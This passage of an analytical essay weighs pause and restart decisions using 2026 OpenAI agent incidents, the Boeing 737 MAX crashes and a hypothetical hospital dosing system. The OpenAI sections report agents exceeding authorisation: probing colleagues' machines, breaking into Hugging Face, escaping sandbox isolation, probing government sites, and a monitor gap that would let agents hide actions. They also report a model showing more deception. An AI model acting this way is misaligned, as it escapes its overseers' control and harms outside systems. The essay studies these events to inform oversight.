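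Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had used another kind of test before restoring access to an internal model that had taken unauthorised actions. It recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitors caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried, but failed, to get into some that belonged to other employees. The failure makes the low rating understandable, but a reviewer deciding on a restart should probably rate such an attempt by what would have happened if it had succeeded, because the July break-in also grew out of small unauthorised steps, some of which had failed at first.

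### Thirty minutes to prove an alert false

OpenAI's most specific change is a new stop rule. Its expanded monitoring system examines a model's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Those teams should pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

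Under the new rule, staff may continue a test after an alert only if they can show that the alert was false. In June, the on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the test. The new rule would have required them to stop it, because they had already traced the alert to agents using a service in a way that nobody had authorised.

An invented example shows how much the burden of proof matters. Suppose the system raises 100 severe alerts, 10 real and 90 false. In half an hour, staff can prove that 4 of the real alerts are real and 70 of the others are false. The remaining 26 are still unclear.

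| Rule | Activities paused | False alarms among them | Real violations that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause unless staff prove the alert false | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Pause only if staff prove the alert real | 4 | 0 | 6 |

OpenAI's rule stops six more violations but causes 20 needless pauses. This is probably a good trade for research, because engineers can usually resume a training run from a saved copy and no customer is waiting for the result.

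The rule works only if the system raises the alert and rates it as severe. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used the July incident to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour. A new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test than this one, which is like replaying the known freeway entries through Waymo's new software.

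Another limitation is that the 30-minute rule covers only stopping a run. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but the 30-minute rule does not specify what evidence is required before a paused run resumes.

OpenAI has since automated part of the process. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes how its safeguards worked in November. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can also order a research workload to stop, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

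### The September pause

On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run got past its isolation and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. Its task was to search a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run, and several days later it paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that it was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

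The known harm was much smaller than in July, but the event contradicted OpenAI's written safety case. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Writing down such assumptions makes it easier to recognise when to stop, because if an event disproves one, the argument for continuing no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

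On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. It described full safety cases as a goal, because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI set two conditions for ending the pause. It had to validate that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Engineers can check directly whether a known gap is closed, but the red-teaming condition is vaguer because OpenAI didn't specify how much testing was needed or what result would count as a pass. OpenAI also told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

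### What OpenAI did before restarting

Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI described the preparations in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. The company had cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training and built an offline environment where they could practise searching and using applications.

OpenAI then told teams of its own agents to try to break out of their sandbox. InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *ШІ-агенти знову намагалися обійти ізоляцію* (2026), describes the tests. The agents tried to reach the internet, get into systems outside their environment and contact agents that should have been unreachable. They worked in copies of the research infrastructure and had its source code, settings and documentation, so they knew more than an ordinary research agent would. In some tests, OpenAI assumed that the inner defences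 had already failed and gave the agents full control of the machine that hosted the sandbox. The models processed hundreds of billions of tokens (small units of text) and found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

This was a much better test than another few weeks of ordinary training. An agent instructed to escape will immediately look for gaps that may go unnoticed for months in ordinary use. Starting with one defence already failed also shows whether the next layer works without it.

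OpenAI could estimate how many flaws the agents have missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 8 flaws and the other finds 10, with 5 in common. The second team has found 5 of the first team's 8, or about 63%. If it found the same share of all the flaws, there are about 16 in total. The teams have found 13 different flaws between them, so about 3 remain. This estimate is too low if both teams use the same model, because they will tend to find and miss the same flaws.

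Cutting off internet access resembles keeping Waymo's cars off freeways, except that some of OpenAI's agents have searched for gaps in their isolation. The agent in September was already supposed to be offline. Restrictions on such systems need repeated testing, including whenever a new model is better at finding flaws.

### How much outsiders could check

OpenAI designed the tests, ran them with its own agents and decided that the results were good enough. It published its detailed account 22 days after training resumed, too late for outsiders to object beforehand. There is public evidence for one result. The agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions. This supports OpenAI's claim that its agents could find important flaws, but does not show that the sandboxes are now secure.

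Outside reviewers had more access to OpenAI's internal monitoring. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the monitoring during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after the restart.

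The number of known incidents was still growing. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters. These notices mean that OpenAI had an incomplete record each time it decided to resume in July, August or September. They do not show that the restart failed, because they came from a review of past activity.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

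During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. One version's good results evidently did not carry over to the next, so a company cannot rely on them after changing the model. OpenAI held the new model back, whereas in April 2025 it had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. The decision was easier this time because the new model had failed tests that OpenAI already treated as important.

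OpenAI continued the product line, releasing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. That month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

### What the response cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the share varies widely between workloads. If running the models in a set of tests costs $10 million, monitoring adds about $2 million. Unlike a pause, monitoring keeps adding costs for as long as the tests run.

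Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing power for investigating the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out staff, outside advisers and delayed research. OpenAI moved people from other work to security and alignment, and said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. The delays were probably the largest part of the cost. Some Astra and cybersecurity workloads were still on hold in mid-August, and some smaller experimental runs were on hold at the start of September.

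Monitoring can also disrupt customers' work. When OpenAI announced that Astra would come with similar monitoring, it warned that the monitoring would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Anthropic's position on pausing

Anthropic, by contrast, argued in a 186-page report in August that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if developers followed the safeguards it set out, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic said these safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause like OpenAI's necessary. OpenAI announced its two-week pause four days later.

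There is a good argument for Anthropic's position. Stopping a model does not repair it, and OpenAI's tests suggest its existing production safeguards would have prevented most of the harm in July. A company with such safeguards working everywhere may gain little from a general pause.

Developers can find it difficult to know whether their safeguards are working everywhere. OpenAI had good safeguards but had not applied them to the tests where they were most needed. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. After an event like that, a developer has to check where else it has failed to apply its safeguards, which is safer to do while the affected work is paused.

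Anthropic's statement did not rule out stopping some work. By 1 September, Anthropic had temporarily paused some AI training, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*.

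## The cost of a false alarm and the cost of continuing

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX, then a new airliner, crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated how many people would die if a fault in the model went uncorrected. The FAA let the other 737 MAXs keep flying, and a second one crashed in March 2019.

### What the FAA did after the first crash

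The fault involved MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicates that the wing is meeting the air too steeply. On Lion Air flight 610, one faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control. The FAA saw the first flight data on 4 November and issued an emergency directive three days later.

According to FAA (2022), the data also showed that the same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew switched off the motor that was tilting the tail surface and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could do the same without any warning about the fault. Two flights, one of which had crashed, were weak evidence for that conclusion.

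The directive told pilots how to recover, as an interim measure until Boeing changed the software. It did not mention MCAS. In written answers that the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) published, the FAA explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency.

On 3 December the FAA completed its risk analysis. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by staff of the Democratic majority, gives the main assumptions:

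- The fleet would number 4,800 aircraft.
- One crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to the fault, even with the directive.
- A crash would kill everyone on board and some people on the ground.
- Boeing would leave the software unchanged.

The FAA estimated that the 737 MAX would have 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The committee gives that life as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45 years.

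The FAA expected a software fix by July 2019. While the fix was pending, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the world fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking linked the two crashes.

The grounding lasted 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that it would cost the company more than $18 billion. The Business Standard's *Events in Boeing's 737 MAX crisis* also reports lawsuits and a criminal investigation. A grounding in November 2018 would also have been expensive, but it would probably have prevented the second crash.

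### Was the estimate wrong, or right and misused?

The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of the estimate. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) reports another FAA figure from the months between the crashes, a risk of 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, 27 times the agency's guideline. If 4,800 aircraft each flew 4,000 hours a year for 30 years, the total would be 576 million hours. At 2.68 per million hours, there would be 1,544 crashes, 1% of which is 15.4. The FAA therefore seems to have started with the higher rate and assumed that pilots would prevent 99% of crashes.

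The next table varies that one assumption. It also assumes that the growing fleet would have flown about 425,000 hours between the directive and 10 March, and a million by July.

| Crews that fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of another crash by 10 March | Expected deaths before a July fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 1% | 5 |
| 10% | 154 | 11% | 51 |
| 50% | 772 | 43% | 254 |

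If half of crews failed to handle the fault, rather than one in 100, a second crash by March was about 40 times as likely. The FAA had reason to doubt the 1% figure before then, because one of the two crews known to have faced the fault had already failed. Boeing had another reason, because in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing told the committee it could find no record of giving the FAA this result.

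The FAA also used the estimate to decide whether people should fly on the aircraft until July. A total for the fleet's whole life can show that the software needs fixing, but not whether people should fly in the meantime. Under the guidelines in a later draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, expected deaths during such a wait should not exceed three, or one if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident. By the reconstruction above, the MAX would have exceeded both limits even if 99% of crews recovered.

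Anyone who believed the 1% figure could still reasonably have kept the MAX flying. US transport officials then valued a prevented death at roughly $10 million, so five expected deaths came to about $50 million, far less than the cost of grounding several hundred airliners for eight months. But at 50%, the expected deaths alone came to $2.5 billion, so the wrong assumption did more damage than the misuse.

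Boeing told FlightGlobal that its analysis agreed with the FAA's. That agreement is weak support if both analyses made the same assumptions about pilots. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's guidance did not explain how to account for uncertainty in such estimates. A range of 15 to 772 crashes would have been harder to act on than 15.4, but it would have shown officials how much the number depended on the pilots.

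### When a pause is worth its cost

The same comparison can be written as a rule. An operator should pause when

p × H > C,

where p is the chance that the event reflects a continuing fault, H is the harm expected from continuing during the investigation if there is such a fault, and C is the cost of pausing. Dividing both sides by H gives the threshold: pause if p is above C/H. For the MAX, p was close to 1 within days, and the dispute was about H. After an anomaly, p is uncertain too.

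The hospital from the first section can work out its threshold using these invented figures:

- A tenfold overdose that reaches a patient does $500,000 of harm on average, counting injury, death and extra treatment.
- A continuing fault would cause one such overdose per 10,000 orders.
- The investigation takes a month.
- The system saves $4 of staff time per order.
- Stopping the system costs another $60,000, because the hospital must set up and check a manual procedure.

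| Decision | H | C | Pause or delay if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause two wards, 10,000 orders a month | $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| Pause the whole hospital, 100,000 orders a month | $5 million | $460,000 | 9% |
| Delay the expansion from 10,000 to 100,000 | $4.5 million | $360,000 | 8% |

Expansion lowers the threshold from 20% to 9% because the harm grows tenfold while the $60,000 stays the same. If every cost of pausing grew tenfold too, the threshold would stay at 20%. Delaying the expansion has the lowest threshold because doctors on the other wards still write their own orders, so the hospital has nothing to switch off there. If p is 15%, the hospital should keep the system running on two wards and delay the expansion.

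The threshold for restarting is also lower than the one for stopping. Once the hospital has set up its manual procedure, another month's pause on the two wards costs only $40,000 in staff time. The hospital should therefore stay paused until p falls below 8%, even though it would not have stopped at 15%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate, which is very uncertain after only one overdose. Across the 95% interval from the first section, H on two wards could be as low as $12,500, and a pause would never be worth its cost, or as high as $2.8 million, and a pause would be worth its cost at a p of 4%. The hospital should use an average over the plausible rates, because the high rates raise the average a lot and a single best guess leaves them out.

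### Costs that are easy to leave out

C should include what patients lose during a pause as well as what the hospital pays. If the pause in AstraZeneca's American vaccine trial had led to deaths, little of that loss would have appeared in the company's accounts. Decision-makers are at least as likely to overestimate C, because they often pay for the pause while others bear the risk of continuing. Boeing and the airlines would have paid for an early grounding of the MAX, while passengers bore the risk of keeping it in service.

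Expanding before a fix is ready can also make the fix more expensive. A government inspector general said the work of installing the permanent fix for a later engine hazard on the MAX grew as Boeing delivered more aircraft, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

How managers treat a false alarm affects the next decision. Suppose a pharmacist stops the hospital's system and the cause turns out to be a mistyped weight. If managers blame her for the lost month, her colleagues will wait until they are more certain before stopping it, and some will no longer record near misses. The hospital would then underestimate both p and H, just as California's disengagement counts made companies look safer when their drivers were reluctant to take over. Managers can avoid this by judging the pharmacist on what she knew when she stopped the system.

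### Alarms that staff learn to ignore

Too many false alarms cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because most alarms turn out to be nothing. A Boeing presentation on cockpit alerts, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, lists alarm fatigue as a hazard.

Hospital studies have measured how often alarms are false and how often clinicians override safety alerts. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive care units in 31 days. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that the researchers checked, 89% were false. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviews studies of computerised drug orders, in which clinicians overrode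 between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Some of those overrides were correct, so the figures do not measure how often clinicians missed a real danger.

A more sensitive alarm can therefore prevent less harm. Suppose the hospital's system drafts 10,000 orders, and ten of them contain a tenfold error. One alert flags all ten, along with 100 correct orders. Staff get used to dismissing it and ignore 40% of the real errors, so they stop six. A stricter alert flags only eight of the errors and ten correct orders. Staff take it more seriously and ignore only 10% of the real errors it flags, so they stop about seven.

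The risk that people will get used to alarms is a good reason to keep minor alerts separate from the few events that trigger a pause. It is a weaker reason to raise the threshold for pausing after a serious injury, because such pauses should be too rare for anyone to get used to them.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The formula treats $500,000 of harm and $500,000 of lost staff time as equal, but a hospital can make up lost time and cannot bring back a patient who has died. The hospital could count irreversible harm more heavily in H, though any weight would be open to dispute. It could also set a limit on risk that applies regardless of the savings. The FAA's draft handbook sets such a limit for airliners, which should not carry passengers "for any period" if the risk to each person exceeds 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

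Such a limit will sometimes stop a system whose benefits outweigh its harms. But it protects patients from an optimistic estimate of C, and it is much easier to apply in the first hour after an event than a calculation with five disputed inputs.

### What a pause can teach

A pause may also prevent harm after it ends, because the hospital may find a fault that would otherwise have kept hurting people. Suppose p is only 5%. Delaying the expansion for a month costs $360,000 and prevents $225,000 of expected harm, so by the simple formula the hospital should expand. But suppose the investigation has a 70% chance of finding the fault if there is one. Without the investigation, the hospital would take two more months to notice the extra overdoses and reverse the expansion. Finding the fault early then prevents another 0.05 × 0.7 × $9 million, or $315,000, of expected harm. This brings the total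 benefit to $540,000, which is more than the delay costs.

The extra $315,000 counts only if the delay makes the hospital more likely to find the fault. It doesn't count if nobody investigates during the delay, or if engineers could investigate equally well during the expansion. In practice, the same engineers would probably be busy setting up the new wards and have less time to investigate.

The long review of the MAX turned up other problems. Boeing and the FAA began with the rules for when MCAS switches on, then examined the system around it. They found a very unlikely fault in the flight computers that would have required pilots to react quickly, and wiring that did not meet separation rules. Boeing corrected both before the aircraft returned to service.

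### When the alternative is more dangerous

The best argument for continuing is that the system replaces something worse. H should count only the harm beyond what would occur during a pause. Suppose the hospital's doctors cause 150 tenfold overdoses per million orders without the system, and the system causes 100 even with its fault. A month's pause on two wards would then raise the expected number of overdoses from 1 to 1.5, so no value of p would justify it. Waymo's crash record supports the same argument for keeping its cars on city streets.

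The MAX should be compared with other airliners, not with staying at home. The National Academies point out that "the only absolutely safe aircraft is one that is out of service", but if the FAA had grounded the MAX in 2018, most passengers would have taken other airliners, including older 737s that do not have MCAS. Almost any other airliner was safer. The MAX had a record of roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights when the FAA did ground it, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*.

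The comparison must also cover the people and tasks the fault affects. An AI system may do better than doctors on average across all orders but worse on children's doses. That average supports keeping the system for adults, but not for children.

The hospital also needs good evidence about both rates. After a single overdose, it cannot be confident that the system's rate is below the doctors' 150 per million. It may not know the doctors' rate either, unless it looked for their errors as carefully as it looks for the system's. If it has this evidence for the wards it plans to add, the argument also supports expansion, and delay would harm the patients there.

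### Why a partial restriction often costs less

Harm and benefit are rarely spread evenly across a system's work. Suppose 5% of the orders on the two wards are for drugs such as insulin and opioids, and these account for 60% of the expected harm. Doctors could write those 500 orders themselves for $2,000 in staff time and $10,000 in set-up costs. This would cut H from $500,000 to $200,000 and leave 95% of the system's work unchanged. The table adds the cost of each choice to the expected harm that remains.

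| Chance of a continuing fault | Continue unchanged | Restrict high-risk drugs | Pause both wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10,000 | $16,000 | $100,000 |
| 15% | $75,000 | $42,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $250,000 | $112,000 | $100,000 |

The restriction is the cheapest choice whenever p is between 4% and 44%, a range wide enough to help a hospital that cannot estimate p precisely. The hospital also does not need to know the root cause, because pharmacists already know which drugs are most dangerous at ten times the dose. But the saving depends on the restricted drugs accounting for 60% of the harm. If they accounted for only 5%, the restriction would remove $25,000 of H and would be worth its cost only if p were above 48%, when a full pause would be cheaper.

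The FAA used a partial restriction in January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight. It grounded 171 aircraft of that model until each passed inspection, while other MAX models continued to fly. The agency also announced that it would not allow Boeing to expand MAX production (FAA, 2024). It set no such limit after the 2018 crash, and the MAX fleet grew by about 60% in less than five months.

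## The evidence to require before expanding an AI system

An operator that has paused a system or delayed its expansion still has to decide what would justify going ahead. The fields covered so far handle this differently.

| | Drug trials | Driverless cars in California | Software releases | AI laboratories (OpenAI, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One serious reaction that the drug may have caused | No fixed number of failures; the company or the regulator judges each case | The new version does much worse than the old one, or has a critical failure that the team defined in advance | A likely violation of a critical security boundary |
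| Default while the cause is unknown | Dosing stops | Driving continues unless the company or the regulator restricts it | Users go back to the old version | The activity stops unless staff prove the alert false within 30 minutes |
| Who decides on the restart | The company if the protocol set the conditions in advance, otherwise the regulator | The company, or the regulator after an official order | The engineers who run the service | The company |
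| Restart evidence | A review of the safety data and a case for the dose and the monitoring | After an order, evidence that the company has corrected the deficiencies | A fix, then another small release | A closed gap and more attacks by testers, with no published pass mark |
| Size of the next step | The same dose or a lower one | Often the full earlier service; a new area needs 25,000 test miles | A few percent of users | One workload at a time |

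None of the four fields consistently requires finding the root cause before a restart. Drug trials are the strictest about stopping after one event, and software teams are the most careful about the size of the next step, so an AI trial can borrow from both. But neither offers a usable figure for how long a system should run without trouble after a rare failure. The 3+3 design used in drug trials adds three more patients after one bad reaction, which would be far too few to show that a rare failure had been fixed.

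### Clean exposure after a failure

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility wanted to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies. That takes 4,602 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure. Engineers would have to fix any fault that caused a failure during the test, because the regulator would not accept a reactor with a known fault. Littlewood and Wright asked how long the next test, after the fix, should be.

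One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This is less cautious than it looks, because it ignores the failure as well as the clean runs before it, and the failure is evidence that the software is worse than people hoped. An operator that restarts the count after every failure will eventually pass, even with bad software.

Littlewood and Wright's alternative keeps the failure and the earlier results in the count. After one failure, the total has to reach 6,635 emergencies, whenever the failure occurred. If the software failed on the 1,000th, it would have to handle another 5,635 without another failure, more than the original test required. If it failed on the last emergency of the original test, it would have to handle only 2,033 more.

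They prefer a stricter rule, which requires a given chance that the software will get through its next stretch of operation without any failure. Being 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 still leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly much higher. Under the stricter rule, the utility could, for example, require a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 emergencies, which also takes about 4,602 emergencies handled without a failure. One failure raises the total to 9,229, so even if it happens at the very end of the first test, the second test must be longer than the first.

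All these figures assume that the fix leaves the failure rate unchanged. This is pessimistic if the fix works, but Littlewood and Wright defend it because some faults matter thousands of times more than others, and nobody knows how much difference removing one has made. They worry more that a fix can introduce a new and worse fault, which their rules make no allowance for.

### How many clean orders the hospital needs

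Suppose the hospital from the first section will expand only when it is 95% confident that fewer than one order in 50,000 causes a serious error that reaches a patient. If it trusts the fix and restarts the count, it needs 150,000 clean orders by the rule of three (3 × 50,000).

If the overdose still counts, the Poisson calculation from the first section applies. Solving e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.05 gives μ = 4.74, and 4.74 × 50,000 is about 237,000 orders. The hospital already has 10,000, so it needs 227,000 more.

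Under the stricter rule, if one event has occurred in N orders, the chance that the next m orders are clean is (N / (N + m))². The version that also starts from 150,000 orders requires a 95% chance that the next 7,900 are clean. After one overdose, N has to be about 303,000 to meet that requirement.

| How the hospital treats the overdose | Further clean orders | Time at 10,000 orders a month |
|---|---|---|
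| Trusts the fix and restarts the count | 150,000 | 15 months |
| Keeps the overdose in the count | 227,000 | 23 months |
| Keeps it in the count, stricter rule | 293,000 | 29 months |

The target is fairly lenient, since one serious error in 50,000 orders means two a month at 100,000 orders a month. If the hospital would accept only one a year at that volume, it would need 3.6 million clean orders, which would take 30 years to collect on two wards.

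Operation without failures is therefore rarely enough on its own to justify expansion. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming for critical software in general is "relatively modest".

### Can earlier confidence shorten the wait?

The hospital might hope to use its pre-launch test results to reduce the number of clean orders required. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much earlier evidence can reduce the road testing needed for driverless cars. Their method needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence before any road testing that a car has a hundredth of the human rate of fatal crashes. Many detailed beliefs are consistent with this partial one, and the method uses whichever is least favorable to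 the car.

If nobody dies, high prior confidence greatly reduces the driving required. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with 90% prior confidence, a car must drive 69 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than a human driver, compared with RAND's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it must drive 476 million.

One death reverses the advantage, and by the same formula the car would then need about 1.6 billion miles, more than 20 times as many. In the least favourable case, the 90% confidence was a belief that the car was nearly perfect, so the death is strong evidence against the belief that was supposed to shorten the test.

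Suppose the hospital's pre-launch tests had made it 90% confident that the error rate was below one in a million, and it assumed that no system could do better than one in a billion. Without an overdose, it would have needed about 39,000 clean orders to meet its target. After one, it needs a total of about 532,000, more than twice as many as a hospital that started with no opinion. This is a worst case, and a hospital that could defend a more detailed prior would need fewer. But the hospital cannot justify expanding the trial by reusing, unchanged, the tests that justified starting it.

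### Evidence from the error itself

An investigation can produce better evidence than waiting, and much faster, but this depends on what the hospital saves in the first few hours. Staff should preserve the patient's record as it stood when the system read it, the instructions the system received, the draft, the exact model version and settings, and what the reviewer saw on the screen. If the supplier updates the model the next day, the hospital may never be able to rerun the order on the system that made the mistake. A contract can require the supplier to keep the old version available.

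Engineers can then try to reproduce the failure, which requires running the saved order many times. Suppose the tenfold error appears in 40 of 200 runs. The engineers notice that a nurse entered the patient's weight in pounds, change it to kilograms and run the order another 200 times without an error. The unit of weight is now a likely cause, and the engineers can predict which other orders should fail. If those orders fail, the explanation is probably right.

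Failing to reproduce the error is weaker evidence. If the system makes this mistake at random on one order in 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 runs. The mistake may also have depended on something outside the order, such as an earlier message in the same session.

The hospital should also search for earlier near misses, starting with the drafts that reviewers corrected. If the overdose is the only tenfold error on record, the more likely explanation is that reviewers catch fewer errors than the hospital thought, or that they correct them without recording it. If reviewers caught 90% of such errors and the system had made only one, there would be only a 10% chance that they missed it. The hospital should also ask staff on other wards, and other hospitals that use the same product, about near misses.

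### Testing the fix and the safety net

A repaired system should pass tests on the original order and on variants with other drugs, weights, ages and layouts. Someone other than the engineers who wrote the fix should choose some of these variants and keep them secret until the test. Waymo's cars encountered a new kind of closure after each restart, so there is a realistic danger that a fix will work only on the recorded failures.

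Tests of this kind need far fewer cases than ordinary use does. Suppose the fault affects only orders with a weight in pounds, and these make up one order in 500. To keep this fault below one serious error in 50,000 orders overall, the system has to fail on fewer than 1% of the orders in pounds. By the rule of three, 300 variants without a failure are enough to show that. In ordinary use, the hospital would need 150,000 orders to show the same thing, because only 300 of them would have a weight in pounds.

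The 300 variants provide no evidence about other faults, including any that the fix introduced, so engineers should also rerun a large sample of orders that the old version got right. This partly addresses Littlewood and Wright's worry about bad fixes, though it will miss a new fault that none of the old orders can trigger.

The hospital also needs proof that staff or software would catch a recurrence before the dose reaches a patient. It can plant errors among the drafts, with someone standing by to remove any that get through, and count how many the reviewers miss. If the system drafts a tenfold error in one order in 1,000, as the estimate in the first section suggests, the hospital's target allows reviewers to miss at most 2% of these errors. Reviewers would have to catch 150 planted errors without a miss to show this with 95% confidence.

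This test is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on why the system makes mistakes. But the test conditions have to match those after expansion. Reviewers who catch every planted error at 10,000 orders a month may miss many at 100,000. They may also read more carefully if they know a test is under way.

Finally, someone outside the launch team should approve the restart and, separately, any expansion. That person needs access to the raw records and the power to ask for more tests or refuse approval. The senior pharmacist in the first section would be suitable, provided she does not report to anyone who helped buy the system. Her review has to come before the decision.

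### Standards for a known, suspected or unknown cause

The less the hospital understands about the overdose, the more evidence it should require before expanding. The counts below come from the earlier calculations. In every case, the hospital also needs the preserved logs, the search for near misses, the planted errors and the outside approval.

| | Cause found | Cause suspected | Cause unknown |
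|---|---|---|---|
| Test for this category | The error appears with the fault, disappears without it, and the explanation predicts other failures | The evidence points to one fault, but engineers cannot turn the error on and off | No explanation has survived testing |
| Condition for restarting on two wards | The fix passes on unseen variants | The system no longer handles orders with the suspected trigger, and a separate check covers the rest | A barrier outside the AI system blocks the harm, whatever the cause |
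| Further clean orders before full expansion | 150,000 | 227,000 | 293,000 |
| How to collect them | Live orders, doubling the volume each month | Live orders on two wards, trial drafts elsewhere | Live orders behind the barrier, trial drafts elsewhere |
| Next step | 20,000 orders a month | One more ward | One more ward, with the barrier in place |

If engineers have found the cause, the hospital can drop the overdose from the count, because it has direct evidence that the fix removed the fault. It still needs exposure to look for other faults, but it can collect this while expanding. With monthly volumes of 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, it would reach 150,000 in four months, whereas two wards would take 15 months. The hospital would stop at the first serious error.

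The steps protect patients from a fix that has failed badly. If the overdose rate were still 100 per million, the system would have less than a 0.1% chance of getting through the first three months and reaching 80,000 orders. At twice the target rate, it would have a 6% chance. That risk seems acceptable if the hospital has also tested the fix and the reviewers directly; otherwise, a slower schedule would be wiser.

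Suspected causes are the hardest category to police, because people who want to expand will tend to say the cause has been found. Requiring a proposed cause to predict new failures makes it harder to mistake a suspected cause for a found one. Intellia's genetic finding, for example, would still count only as suspected.

When the cause is unknown, the barrier provides most of the protection. In the hospital, it could be a rule in the pharmacy software, with no AI involved, that blocks any order more than three times the usual dose. This rule would have stopped the overdose whether the system misread a weight, misplaced a decimal point or did something nobody has thought of. But it would not stop the same unknown fault from causing a different harm, such as an order for the wrong drug, so the hospital needs the largest count in this category even with the barrier in place.

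The hospital can reach these counts sooner than the trial-scale figures suggest by adding the drafts proposed in the first section, which nobody carries out, and using software to compare them with the doctors' orders. With 10,000 live orders and 90,000 of these drafts a month, it could reach 227,000 in about ten weeks and 293,000 in about three months, without exposing any new patients to the system. The comparison would detect even the tenfold errors that a reviewer would have caught, so a clean record would be stronger evidence about the system than the same record on live wards. It would not test the reviewers, so the hospital still needs the planted errors.

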